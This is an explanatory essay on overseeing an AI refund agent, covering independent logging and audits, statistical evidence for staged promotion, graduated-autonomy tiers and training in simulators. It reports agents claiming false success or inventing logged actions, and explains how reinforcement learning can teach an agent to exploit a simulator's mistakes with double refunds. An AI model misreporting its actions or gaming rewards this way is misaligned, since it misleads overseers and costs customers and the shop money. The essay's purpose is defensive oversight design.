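The log should still include the agent's statements, recorded as statements. If the agent told a customer at 10:21 that "your refund is on its way", a program can check that statement against the executor's records. If they show no executed refund for that ticket, staff can contact the customer before they spend two weeks waiting for it.

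### What a log can't prove about itself

The executor's log is independent of the model, but the same team usually runs both. Suppose the shop tells its auditor that a person approved every refund the agent sent in March. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that such a claim can be checked only if four things are fixed in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for judging it supported, contradicted or undecidable.

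Zhao and colleagues then show with two imagined worlds why the team's own log can't support the claim. Translated to refunds, the argument runs as follows:

1. In one world, the executor sends refunds A and B, both approved. The log contains A and B.
2. In the other world, it also sends refund C, which nobody approved, and doesn't log it. The log again contains A and B.
3. An auditor who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with C, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world without it. The only verdict that is right in both is "undecidable".

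Cryptography doesn't make a log more complete. Some systems link their records in a hash chain, in which each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits become visible if an outside party holds an earlier fingerprint. Others add signatures, which show who supplied the records. But A and B have valid signatures in both worlds, and C was never in the chain. In an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, the agent's own software kept a log protected by a hash chain, and the chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs in ascending order: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A higher rank only makes existing records harder to tamper with.

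The auditor can settle the question with an independent record. Stripe's own list of refunds contains C, so if the approval system's records for March are complete and contain no approval for C, that one refund is enough to contradict the claim. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the auditor needs a record that would have shown *any* unapproved refund.

Zhao and colleagues assume in their proofs that the audited team may leave actions out but never invents any. The studies of false success suggest that an agent that writes the log may also invent actions. The impossibility result still holds, since a log that may contain invented actions proves even less. But an entry that appears only in the agent's log then can't contradict a claim either, because the action may not have happened.

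### Checking both logs against each other

The independent record can come from the receiving system, like Stripe's list, or from a gateway. A gateway is a separate program that every outgoing request has to pass through. It keeps its own log, and ideally another team runs it. The shop needs a gateway for actions that the receiving system doesn't list conveniently, such as emails.

The comparison has to run in both directions. Checking the shop's log against Stripe finds refunds that the shop believes it paid but didn't, and checking Stripe against the log finds refunds that the executor never recorded. Comparing only totals can miss both errors. Suppose that in one week the log contains 470 confirmed refunds and Stripe also lists 470. Matching them by action identifier might find 467 in both, three only in the log and three only in Stripe, so six entries need an explanation even though the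 totals agree.

Nian and colleagues define two measures that fit this check. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, here 467 of 470, or 99.4%, if Stripe's list is complete. *Record fidelity* is the share of required fields that the log preserves for each recorded action. If the shop requires twelve fields and the executor never saves the approver, fidelity is still 92%, but nobody can tell from the log whether a person approved any of those refunds. Which field is missing therefore matters more than the average, so the shop should list the rules it wants to check before it chooses the fields.

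The worked example by Zhao and colleagues, in which an agent emails documents for a firm, has three situations that the shop should prepare for:

- The agent's chat window logged that a user confirmed an email, but the separate system that issues permissions had no record of one. Under the firm's policy this was a violation. A refund approval should likewise come from the approval system, not from a "yes" that the agent's own software recorded.
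- Somebody lost an hour of the permission records while moving storage. The missing permission may have existed, so the verdict for that hour's email is undecidable, and the lost log is a fault in itself.
- The gateway showed four emails from the agent's account and the signed agent log contained three. A person might have used the same account, so nobody could tell who sent the fourth. If the shop's staff and its executor use separate Stripe credentials, a refund that appears only in Stripe at least has a known sender.

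### Receipts signed by the receiving system

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, goes further and proposes that every service that receives an agent's call sign a receipt for it. In his protocol, Sello, the agent presents a permission token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service performs or refuses the action and records the action's type, result and time, along with fingerprints of the input and output. It encrypts this receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public log that outsiders can check for tampering. The owner later collects the token's receipts, verifies their signatures and decrypts them. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt, since neither holds the service's signing key.

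This would help most when the owner of an agent doesn't control the machines it runs on. A missing receipt doesn't mean the agent did nothing, because the agent may have used a service that doesn't issue receipts. The operator of the public log could also withhold some receipts, and the ones it returned would still pass every check. A dishonest service could sign a false receipt. Figuera concedes that no service had adopted Sello by 2026 and that services have little reason to. The shop can get much of the benefit today by downloading Stripe's list of refunds every night with credentials that the agent's team can't use.

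### Privacy and storage

The action log needs little storage. If each of 500 weekly refunds produces seven records of two kilobytes, the log grows by about 7 megabytes a week. One of Figuera's signed receipts takes 467 bytes, so 500 would add less than a quarter of a megabyte. Customers' photos and full conversation transcripts take far more space. Recording also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before execution and writing a tamper-evident record, and a Sello receipt takes the service about half a millisecond of computing time.

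Privacy is harder, because the fields that make a log useful to an auditor also show what customers bought, what they complained about and whether the shop suspects them of fraud. Zhao and colleagues advise giving the second record only the fields that the decision rule uses, and limiting who can access it and how long it is kept. The nightly copy from Stripe could therefore hold the action identifier, amount, status and time, without names or addresses.

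Fingerprints can replace some of the content, as in Figuera's receipts. An auditor who obtains the original message can check it against its fingerprint but can't reconstruct the message from the fingerprint alone. Short texts are less protected than long ones, because somebody who knows that a field contains an order number can compute the fingerprint of every possible number until one matches. The shop should therefore add a random secret value before computing the fingerprint. Figuera encrypts the fingerprints, but anyone can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts share a token.

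The rule against deleting records also conflicts with a customer's request for deletion. The shop can reduce the conflict by storing names, addresses and photos in a separate database and keeping only a reference in the log. If the shop deletes the customer's entry from that database, the log still shows that the executor sent 40 dollars on a given date and who approved it.

### What standards and law ask for

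Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. After a change to the law in July 2026, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or product, and a shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. It also doesn't require separate records for proposed, simulated and executed actions, so a system could log events automatically and still leave a reader unable to tell a simulated payment from a real one.

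Technical standards are more specific but unfinished. A September 2026 draft on agent identity and permissions from the IETF, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records with seven minimum fields. According to Zhao and colleagues, these fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log could meet that minimum by recording "refund requested" without the order or the 40 dollars. The draft does distinguish a local confirmation from an authorisation, which is close to the difference between a "yes" in the agent's chat and a record from the approval system. Two logging standards, one international and one European, had not been published when Zhao and colleagues wrote in September.

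OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, also has conventions for AI agents. The 2025 versions, which were still in development, recorded a tool call as one timed entry with the tool's name and a call identifier. The call's arguments and result were optional, and no standard field showed whether a result was real or a stand-in. A shop that builds its log on these conventions has to add fields for that, the stage and the approver, and write a separate entry for each change of state.

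## How much safety evidence each stage gives and when to promote

A log that separates the stages lets the shop count the agent's errors at each one. But a clean record is stronger evidence of safety at some stages than at others, because each stage only tests for failures that can happen there.

| Stage | Claim its records can support | Assumption needed | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
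| Simulated environment | The agent handles the cases that engineers wrote, including rare and hostile ones | The stand-in replies as the real system would, and the agent doesn't behave better because it recognises a test | Cases nobody thought of; how common each case is |
| Replay of past tickets | How often the agent's next step is wrong on last month's tickets | Customers will write much as they did last month | The rest of the conversation once the agent departs from the old one |
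| Shadow execution | How often the agent's first proposed refund is wrong on current tickets | Reviewers recognise a wrong proposal | Real payment replies; customers' reactions |
| Approval of each action | How often the agent proposes wrong refunds, and what follows the approved ones | The shop knows what share of wrong proposals its staff catch | The refunds that staff rejected; the agent without an approver |
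| Limited live use | How often a refund within the caps goes wrong, and what it costs | The shop assigns customers at random, and somebody finds the wrong refunds | Refunds above the caps; customers who adapt once the agent answers everyone |
| Full use | How often refunds go wrong under present conditions | The agent and the customers stay as they are | The next version and the next season |

### Why counts from different stages don't add up

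Suppose the agent has completed 10,000 simulated refunds, 1,500 shadow refunds and 50 live refunds without a failure. Reporting a total of 11,550 clean refunds would be misleading because the stages don't test for the same failures. In shadow execution, a refund fails if a reviewer judges the agent's proposal wrong. Live use could also produce a real double payment after a timeout, and only 50 of the 11,550 refunds could have failed in that way.

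Engineers also choose difficult tickets for the simulator to find faults, rather than sampling the tickets the shop's customers send, so the tests don't show how often customers will run into those faults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) illustrates why this matters with an old study of nine IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten. An engineer who has fixed 100 problems in the simulator therefore can't tell from that number how much safer the agent has become.

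### The rule of three

A record without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. As with rare failures in a replay, the chance of n clean refunds in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ if each fails independently with probability p. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. They state the rule for more than 30 trials.

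| Clean record | Upper limit on the failure rate | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 shadow refunds (three weeks) | 0.2% | Wrong proposals only |
| 50 live refunds (one week at 10% of volume) | About 6% | Wrong proposals and failed or repeated payments |
| 30,000 live refunds (60 weeks at full volume) | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | The same |

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows that a long clean record can be weak evidence of safety. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) roughly estimates that the machine gave about 50,000 treatments before its first known overdose in June 1985. By the rule of three, that record only put the overdose rate below 6 in 100,000. By early 1987, the machine had given six massive overdoses in about 100,000 treatments.

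"95% confidence" here means that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the agent's failure rate is below the limit. To claim that, the shop would also have to state what it believed about the failure rate before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings.

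A single failure greatly increases the number of actions needed to support the same claim. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. If one live refund fails, the shop needs about 47,000 refunds to claim a failure rate under 1 in 10,000, which takes 95 weeks.

Upper limits on the rates of different kinds of failure can be added, although the counts can't. If at most 0.2% of proposals are wrong and at most 6% of live refunds go wrong in execution, then at most 6.2% fail in one way or the other. This sum is probably too high, because both rates would have to be at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also objects that combining such limits compounds their pessimism.

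Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, go further and argue that cautious limits can lead to poor decisions later. A shop that budgets for a 6% failure rate expects 30 wrong refunds a week at full volume, and might keep paying staff to prevent errors that the agent rarely makes. Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the agent's record with what people already know. The estimate then depends on the starting assumption. After 50 clean refunds, two standard ways of assuming no prior knowledge give average failure rates of 1.9% and 1.0%. The shop does have prior knowledge from its shadow run, but it has to judge how far that applies to live use. It seems sensible to use the upper limit to check whether the shop could bear the loss, and a best estimate to decide whether promotion is likely to be worthwhile.

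### When similar refunds count as fewer

The rule of three assumes independent trials. If a faulty batch of lamps leads to ten refunds, an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle all ten correctly, so the ten show less than ten unrelated refunds would. A common approximation for groups of m similar cases with correlation ρ is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A correlation of 0 means that the outcomes in a group are unrelated, and 1 means that the cases always succeed or fail together. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, 1,500 shadow refunds count as about 536 independent ones (1,500 ÷ 2.8), so the upper limit rises from 0.2% to about 0.56%. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the shop would need 84,000 clean live refunds instead of 30,000, which would take more than three years at full volume.

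The correlation is hard to estimate when nothing has failed. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety test for workplace agents, avoids estimating it by drawing repeated random samples from its 76 source tasks and including every case derived from each chosen task. This gives realistic error margins when there are some failures. If no case failed, no sample contains a failure, so the method gives a failure rate of exactly zero with an error margin of zero. A team that has seen no failures therefore still needs the rule of three and a cautious guess at the correlation.

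### What makes past operation count

Engineers who build safety-related electronics often want to reuse a part because it has worked well elsewhere. Their standards allow this under the name "proven in use". In IEC 61508, the general standard, this means showing that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the part's safety function, according to *Assurance of System Safety* (2019). Schäbe and Braband derive the conditions from the statistics behind such claims. Translated to the refund agent, they are:

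- The system hasn't changed. A part with a bug fixed usually counts as a different part.
- The conditions of use are typical, and they are similar to those in which the part will work next.
- Staff can observe every failure, and the log contains all failures and all use.

The Ariane 5 rocket did not meet the condition on use. It reused a guidance component and its software from Ariane 4, and the engineers reduced testing because the software had worked there. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, a number exceeded the range the software could handle, and the guidance computers crashed.

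An agent's error rate can change when a shop's mix of cases changes, even if nobody alters the agent. Suppose, as before, that the agent gets 1% of routine refunds and 16% of harder ones wrong. If harder cases rise from 20% to 40% of the total after Christmas, the overall error rate rises from 4% to 7%. Zhao describes the same effect in published tests of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed the model's estimated reliability.

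A clean record is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss failures. If reviewers catch a share c of wrong refunds and find none in n shadow refunds, the upper limit on the rate of wrong refunds is 3/(n × c). For 1,500 shadow refunds, that limit is 0.24% if reviewers catch 85% of wrong refunds and 1.4% if they catch 14%.

The log also needs to record the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. It finds that records that don't separate these errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. The shop should likewise count wrong refunds and wrong refusals separately.

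### What a new model, prompt or tool does to the count

Under the strict rule, any change restarts the count. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that the software must stay identical down to the binary file throughout the record, which must cover a year or longer under IEC 61508, so developers can't quickly improve a model by retraining it. For a language-model service, Zhao's list of what must stay the same includes the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, the filters and the routing of requests. A shop that rents its model should therefore lock the exact version, since a supplier's update would end the record without the shop noticing.

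Some of the old evidence can survive, depending on the change:

- A new model can behave differently on any ticket, so all the counts restart.
- A new prompt can too, even if it differs by one sentence. But the shop can replay 1,500 past tickets with both prompts. If the proposals are identical on every ticket, the two versions probably differ on fewer than 0.2% of such tickets, and the shop can add 0.2% to its old limit on wrong proposals. A random element in the model's replies may spoil this comparison, because even the same version can differ from itself.
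- A new tool allows actions that the old count never covered. It may also change when the agent uses the refund tool, so that count restarts as well.
- A repair to the executor leaves the record of proposals intact, provided that the agent gets the same replies as before. The record of payments restarts.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) object to treating old evidence as either fully valid or worthless. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through a winter without failure and now faces a summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and starts out 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor wants to show that the summer rate is below 1 in 1,000. Under the least favourable assumptions that fit these beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter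 scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

The car's software stays the same in this example, and the researchers leave software changes to future work, so the figure of 120 doesn't apply to a new version of the refund agent. Still, it suggests discounting an old record heavily, even when there are good reasons to trust it.

### Estimating results of actions nobody took

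The shop may also want to know how a new agent would have done on past tickets where staff chose a different action. Shadow execution can't supply those missing outcomes, but the shop can sometimes estimate them from past decisions if some of those decisions were left to chance. Statisticians call this method off-policy evaluation, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Suppose the shop had a program choose a response at random for each of 1,000 small damage claims, with a 20% chance of a refund and an 80% chance of a voucher. Half of the claims came with a photo. The new agent would refund claims with a photo and send vouchers for the rest. The shop wants to know how many customers would then dispute the charge with their bank.

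Only the claims where the program happened to choose what the agent would have chosen are useful. Each one stands in for similar claims that got the other response, so its weight is 1 divided by the probability of the choice:

| Claim and response | Number in the log | Disputes | Weight | Weighted disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, refund | 100 | 2 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 10 |
| No photo, voucher | 400 | 40 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 50 |

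The estimate is 60 disputes per 1,000 claims, or 6%. Without the weights, it would have been 42 disputes in 500 claims, or 8.4%, because vouchers are overrepresented among the matching claims.

The estimate becomes unstable when the old policy rarely took the action. If the program had refunded 1% of claims, there would be about five refunds with a photo, each with a weight of 100. One dispute among them would move the estimate by ten percentage points. Zhao writes that "weighting cannot replace observations from excluded regions." If the program had never refunded claims with a photo, for example, there would be no refunds to weight.

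Staff decisions usually have this problem, because staff always refuse some kinds of claim. Staff also act on things that aren't in the log, such as how a customer sounded on the phone. If they refund the customers who sound honest, the refunds in the log will look safer than the agent's refunds would be. Joshi and colleagues therefore want analysts to test how much the result depends on such assumptions.

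The alternative is to reconstruct what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Researchers therefore simulate the drive without braking, and the answer depends on the simulation. A shop has no good simulation of an angry customer, but it could create the missing data by paying a random 5% of the small refunds that the agent proposes and staff would refuse. With 60 such proposals a week and a limit of 20 dollars each, that costs at most about 60 dollars a week. The log has to record the 5% probability, because nobody can calculate how much weight to give these refunds without it.

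### Enough evidence for the next step

To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the shop needs 30,000 clean live refunds, but it wants the claim before it sends that many. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), only deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches the average American driver.

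They propose that the developer show only that a mishap is unlikely during a limited amount of further operation, which they call the confidence horizon, rather than prove a rate that will hold for the system's whole life. If that period goes well, the longer record justifies a longer horizon. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives a similar account of aircraft certification, in which confidence is first needed only for about six months and a few aircraft.

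The simplest textbook formula gives a rough estimate by assuming that every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. After n clean refunds, the chance that the next m are also clean is then (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). After 1,500 clean refunds, that chance stays above 90% for about the next 167. Bishop and colleagues reject such convenient starting assumptions and calculate the worst case over all the ones that fit the evidence. They also show that when volume grows, the evidence covers less time. If the shop goes from 50 to 250 refunds a week, it will process 167 refunds in less than a week instead of more than three.

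The shop can afford a few ordinary wrong refunds, so it doesn't need a period without any. It only needs to know that the likely loss before the next review is bearable, which is much easier to support than the 1 in 10,000 figure.

### AWS's tiers

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scheme that changes an agent's permissions automatically. Software scores the agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency makes up 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each.

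| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Write as well; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. Promotion is deliberately slow, and the agent's score must stay at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the entire window. This gap keeps an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. Demotion is immediate if safety falls below a separate floor or the software detects an injected instruction.

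Fifty actions are very little evidence for promotion. Even if all 50 are clean, the failure rate could be almost 6%, which would mean up to 30 wrong refunds a week at full volume. An agent that gets 2% of its actions wrong has a 36% chance of 50 clean ones in a row. The window also includes lookups, so if a refund takes four lookups and three writes, 50 actions cover only about seven refunds. After seven clean refunds, the failure rate could still be as high as about 35%.

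An agent could also reach T4 with some wrong actions. If the accuracy score is the share of correct actions and the agent is perfect in everything else, it could get 7 of 50 actions wrong and still score 96.5, which is enough. The separate safety floor might not catch these errors, because AWS's safety score covers boundaries, hostile content and permitted tools. An undeserved 40-dollar refund made through the permitted tool could pass all of those checks.

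Still, AWS's 50-action window is enough to notice that an agent has started getting a fifth of its actions wrong, and immediate demotion shortens the time in which a failing agent can do damage. AWS also blocks forbidden calls at every tier, using rules enforced outside the agent's own software. It mixes test cases with known correct behaviour into the live traffic, and caps the safety score according to the share of proposals that people reject. Before release, a single unauthorised tool call in a hostile test blocks a new version.

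Of these protections, rules such as a refund cap are the strongest because, unlike demotion, they don't depend on anyone detecting the failure. The seeded cases give the shop evidence it can count. If 1% of its 2,000 weekly tickets were seeds, three weeks without a failure on them would put the failure rate on such cases below 5%. The rejection signal largely disappears at T4, where nobody approves actions in advance.

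The scheme therefore looks sound for demotion but too lenient for promotion to T4. AWS gives no results from agents that have used it. AWS also doesn't describe moving an agent to a lower tier when a new model or prompt passes the release tests, so a new version might inherit permissions that the old one earned. Separate AWS guidance is stricter about who approves changes. It classes model changes and increases in autonomy as high risk, and requires automated tests, then approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

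### A promotion rule written in advance

A shop that sets its threshold after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one the agent has already met. A practitioner's blog, tianpan.co (2026), recommends fixing the numbers before deployment and suggests, among other conditions, an error rate below 0.5% on write operations over 500 operations or 30 days, whichever takes longer. Fixing the rule in advance is good advice, but meeting this threshold over 500 operations doesn't show that the true error rate is below 0.5%. Two errors in 500 operations meet the threshold, but the upper limit on the true rate is then about 1.3%. An agent that gets 1% of its writes wrong would meet the threshold about one time in eight. Zhao's remedy is to compare the threshold with the upper limit instead of the observed rate.

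The shop can base its threshold on the cost of human approval. At 30 dollars an hour for an employee, a two-minute check of a refund costs about 1 dollar. An approver who catches 85% of wrong refunds saves an average of 34 dollars for each wrong one proposed, so approval costs more than it saves when fewer than about 3% of refunds are wrong. The agent gets 4% wrong overall, so it isn't ready to handle all refunds without approval. But it gets only 1% of routine refunds wrong, so the shop could promote those and keep the harder ones under approval.

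The shop might write this rule for moving routine refunds from 10% to 50% of customers:

1. The rule covers one version of the agent and refunds of up to 100 dollars per order, for customers with a delivery record and no earlier claim that year. The executor applies this definition, so the agent can't decide which refunds are routine.

2. The evidence is the next 400 such refunds that the executor sends without approval to randomly selected customers, with at most one per customer. At 40 a week, this takes ten weeks. A reviewer checks each refund, and each stays open for another 30 days in case the payment fails or the customer disputes the charge. If one faulty product dominates the sample, the shop extends it.

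3. The agent passes if reviewers find at most four wrong refunds and no double payment, payment to the wrong person or breach of a cap. If reviewers found every mistake, six wrong refunds would still keep the upper limit below 3%. At a catch rate of 85%, the number drops to four. If staff catch fewer than 85% of the seeded mistakes during the trial, the result doesn't count.

4. The technical lead and the business owner decide once, after the last refund has been open for 30 days. They don't promote the agent early because the first weeks look good, since repeated checks give a poor agent more chances to pass by luck. The stop rule still applies every day.

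5. After promotion, the caps grow only in line with volume. One double payment, payment to the wrong person or breach of a cap sends all refunds back to human approval at once, and so does the stop rule. A new model, prompt or tool ends the permission until the new version has earned its own.

6. If the agent fails, the shop doesn't simply start another count of 400. It has to find the cause, change the agent and run the new version in shadow execution first.

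An agent that gets 3% of routine refunds wrong would pass this test less than 3% of the time. One that gets 1% wrong would pass about three times in four. One that gets 2% wrong would pass only about one time in five, even though promoting it would save money. A larger sample would let the shop recognise more good agents, but at 40 routine refunds a week, doubling the sample would take another ten weeks.

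## What the agent may learn from each stage

When an agent fails its promotion test, the shop has to change the agent, and by then the shop has thousands of records that could help. In some, Stripe moved real money, while in others a program simulated the result. Both kinds can improve an agent, but it learns different things from each.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves through trial and error. Each record contains a situation, an action, a result and a reward, a number that rates how things went. For the broken lamp, the situation is the ticket and the order, the action is the 40-dollar refund, and the result is Stripe's reply and whatever the customer writes next. The reward might be 1 if a reviewer thinks the agent resolved the ticket correctly and 0 if not. Training then adjusts the model so that actions with high rewards become more likely.

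Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version for language models, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the choices in an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a ticket succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 attempts get the same reward, the agent learns nothing from them.

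The shop can't do this with live tickets because it can answer each customer only once. It also has few live refunds, and some of their results arrive weeks later. A simulation can produce many refunds and show their results without the wait.

### Real and simulated experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, combined real and simulated practice in a 1991 design named Dyna. It repeats four steps:

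1. The agent acts in the real world and records what happens.
2. The record improves the agent directly.
3. The same record improves a model of the world, which predicts the result and reward of an action.
4. The agent practises against that model many times before it next acts for real.

Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, proposes this loop for language-model agents whose real actions are slow, expensive or risky. These agents would practise mostly in a learned simulator and act in the real world sparingly. Yang stresses that the real records should improve the simulator as well as the agent. For example, if a customer's bank returns a refund, the shop should add such returns to its stand-in payment system so that the agent also meets them while practising. This position paper argues for the design but doesn't test it on a refund agent or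 anything similar.

In a 2025 essay, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI was entering an "era of experience", in which agents would learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions instead of from human examples. People disagree about whether a simulated result counts as such a consequence. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that training doesn't need a perfectly realistic environment, only interactions that are varied, informative and consistent about cause and effect. The objection is that the agent has experience only of the simulator. For example, if a language model made up Stripe's reply, the agent has learned how that model predicts Stripe would reply.

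I think only some lessons from a simulator apply to live use, and a shop can usually tell which ones. An agent can learn in a simulator to look up the order before proposing a refund, because that habit works equally well with the real system. It can't learn there how many customers dispute a charge after receiving a voucher, unless somebody has put real figures into the simulator.

### DreamGym

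Chen and colleagues built DreamGym, in which a language model simulates the environment. For each action, it receives the task, the history so far and similar recorded interactions, reasons about what the action would cause, and writes the next state. It also gives a reward of 1 if the agent has completed the task. The same model generates new tasks, mostly by varying those the agent solves about half the time, since a mix of successes and failures gives the agent the most to learn from.

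The researchers trained three small models, each with GRPO and an older method, PPO. They compared training for 80,000 steps in the benchmark's environment, training only in DreamGym, and training in DreamGym followed by 5,000 steps in the benchmark's environment. A run has about ten steps, so 5,000 steps are roughly 500 runs. The table averages the six success rates for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | 80,000 real steps | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
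|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (finding and buying products) | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena-Lite (using websites) | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

Simulation followed by a little real training beat real training alone in 15 of the 18 comparisons, with about 6% of the real steps. Simulation alone was usually somewhat worse on WebShop and ALFWorld. It was better on WebArena-Lite, but that benchmark is poorly suited to real training because it has no reliable way to reset the websites, and the scores stayed low. (The paper's text mentions success rates above 30% there, but its results table has nothing above 14.5%.)

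An agent trained with "DreamGym only" still relies indirectly on real data, because Chen and colleagues trained the simulator on recorded interactions with the same benchmarks. The simulator's quality depended on how many recordings it was trained on. A shop without a log of real payment replies couldn't build an equivalent simulator.

### Simia and *From Word to World*

In Simia, training in simulation beat training in the real environment. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, compared the two on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving documents, calendars and email. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on example runs, then gave it reinforcement learning on tasks that needed one application and tested it on tasks that needed two or three. In the simulated version, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the office software's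 replies and judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Examples, then the real OfficeBench environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Examples, then the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The published percentages appear to come from only about 50 tasks of each kind. If so, simulation led by two or three tasks in each column, which is enough to say that it kept up with the real environment, but not that it is better in general.

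*From Word to World*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), compares training on real and simulated runs. The same agent produced 1,000 successful runs in the real environment and 1,000 in a simulator, and the researchers trained a fresh model to imitate each set. On SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory, the two models did about equally well, and a model trained on all 2,000 runs did better than either. On WebShop, the simulated runs were similarly useful.

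The simulator was trained on 40,000 real runs in SciWorld and 70,000 in WebShop, so the 1,000 simulated runs took little extra work once that real data had been collected. The simulator also labelled its own runs as successful or not, so some of the 1,000 may have been failures.

In all these studies, the "real" environment is software that researchers built for testing. The experiments show that a language model can stand in for a benchmark well enough to train an agent. None of them involved real customers, who could lose patience, or real banks, which could return the money.

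### Why simulation can win

Li, Inan and colleagues give an example from OfficeBench that explains part of Simia's result. When an agent made a bad calendar entry, the real environment returned a short, fixed error message. The simulator returned an explanation that the entry clashed with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the entry and earned the reward. The agent presumably learned more than to rely on such explanations, because it still did well in the final test with the short messages.

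A shop can use this without a language model. If its refund sandbox returns "refused: 25 of the 40 dollars already refunded" instead of just an error code, the agent may be able to work out what to do next.

Simulation also gives an agent far more practice at a suitable level of difficulty. When Chen and colleagues removed the generator of new tasks from DreamGym, the agent's success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. Removing the simulator's reasoning lowered it to 55.8%.

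### How an agent comes to exploit a simulator's errors

A simulator that is good enough for testing an agent may not be good enough for training it. A wrong reply from the simulator spoils one test result, but training makes the agent more likely to do whatever the simulator rewards, including actions it rewards by mistake.

Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a hard ticket earn nothing. In the other attempt, the agent pays a second refund on an order it has already refunded in full. The simulator has lost track of the refunded total, the simulated customer is delighted, and the judging model gives a reward of 1. By the GRPO formula, this attempt has an advantage of about 3.9, more than twice that of each success in the earlier example. Training reinforces a false success more strongly when it is rarer. The agent then tries double refunds more often, finds that they keep working, and may soon use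 them on most hard tickets, even if it has no intent to cheat.

The judge's errors are easy to miss if the simulator is also the judge, as in Simia and DreamGym. *From Word to World* checks for them directly by taking the actions from simulated runs and replaying them in the actual environment. In TextWorld, a text adventure, every run by the small model GPT-4o-mini succeeded according to one simulator, but only 69% succeeded on replay. Stronger agents' success rates usually fell much less.

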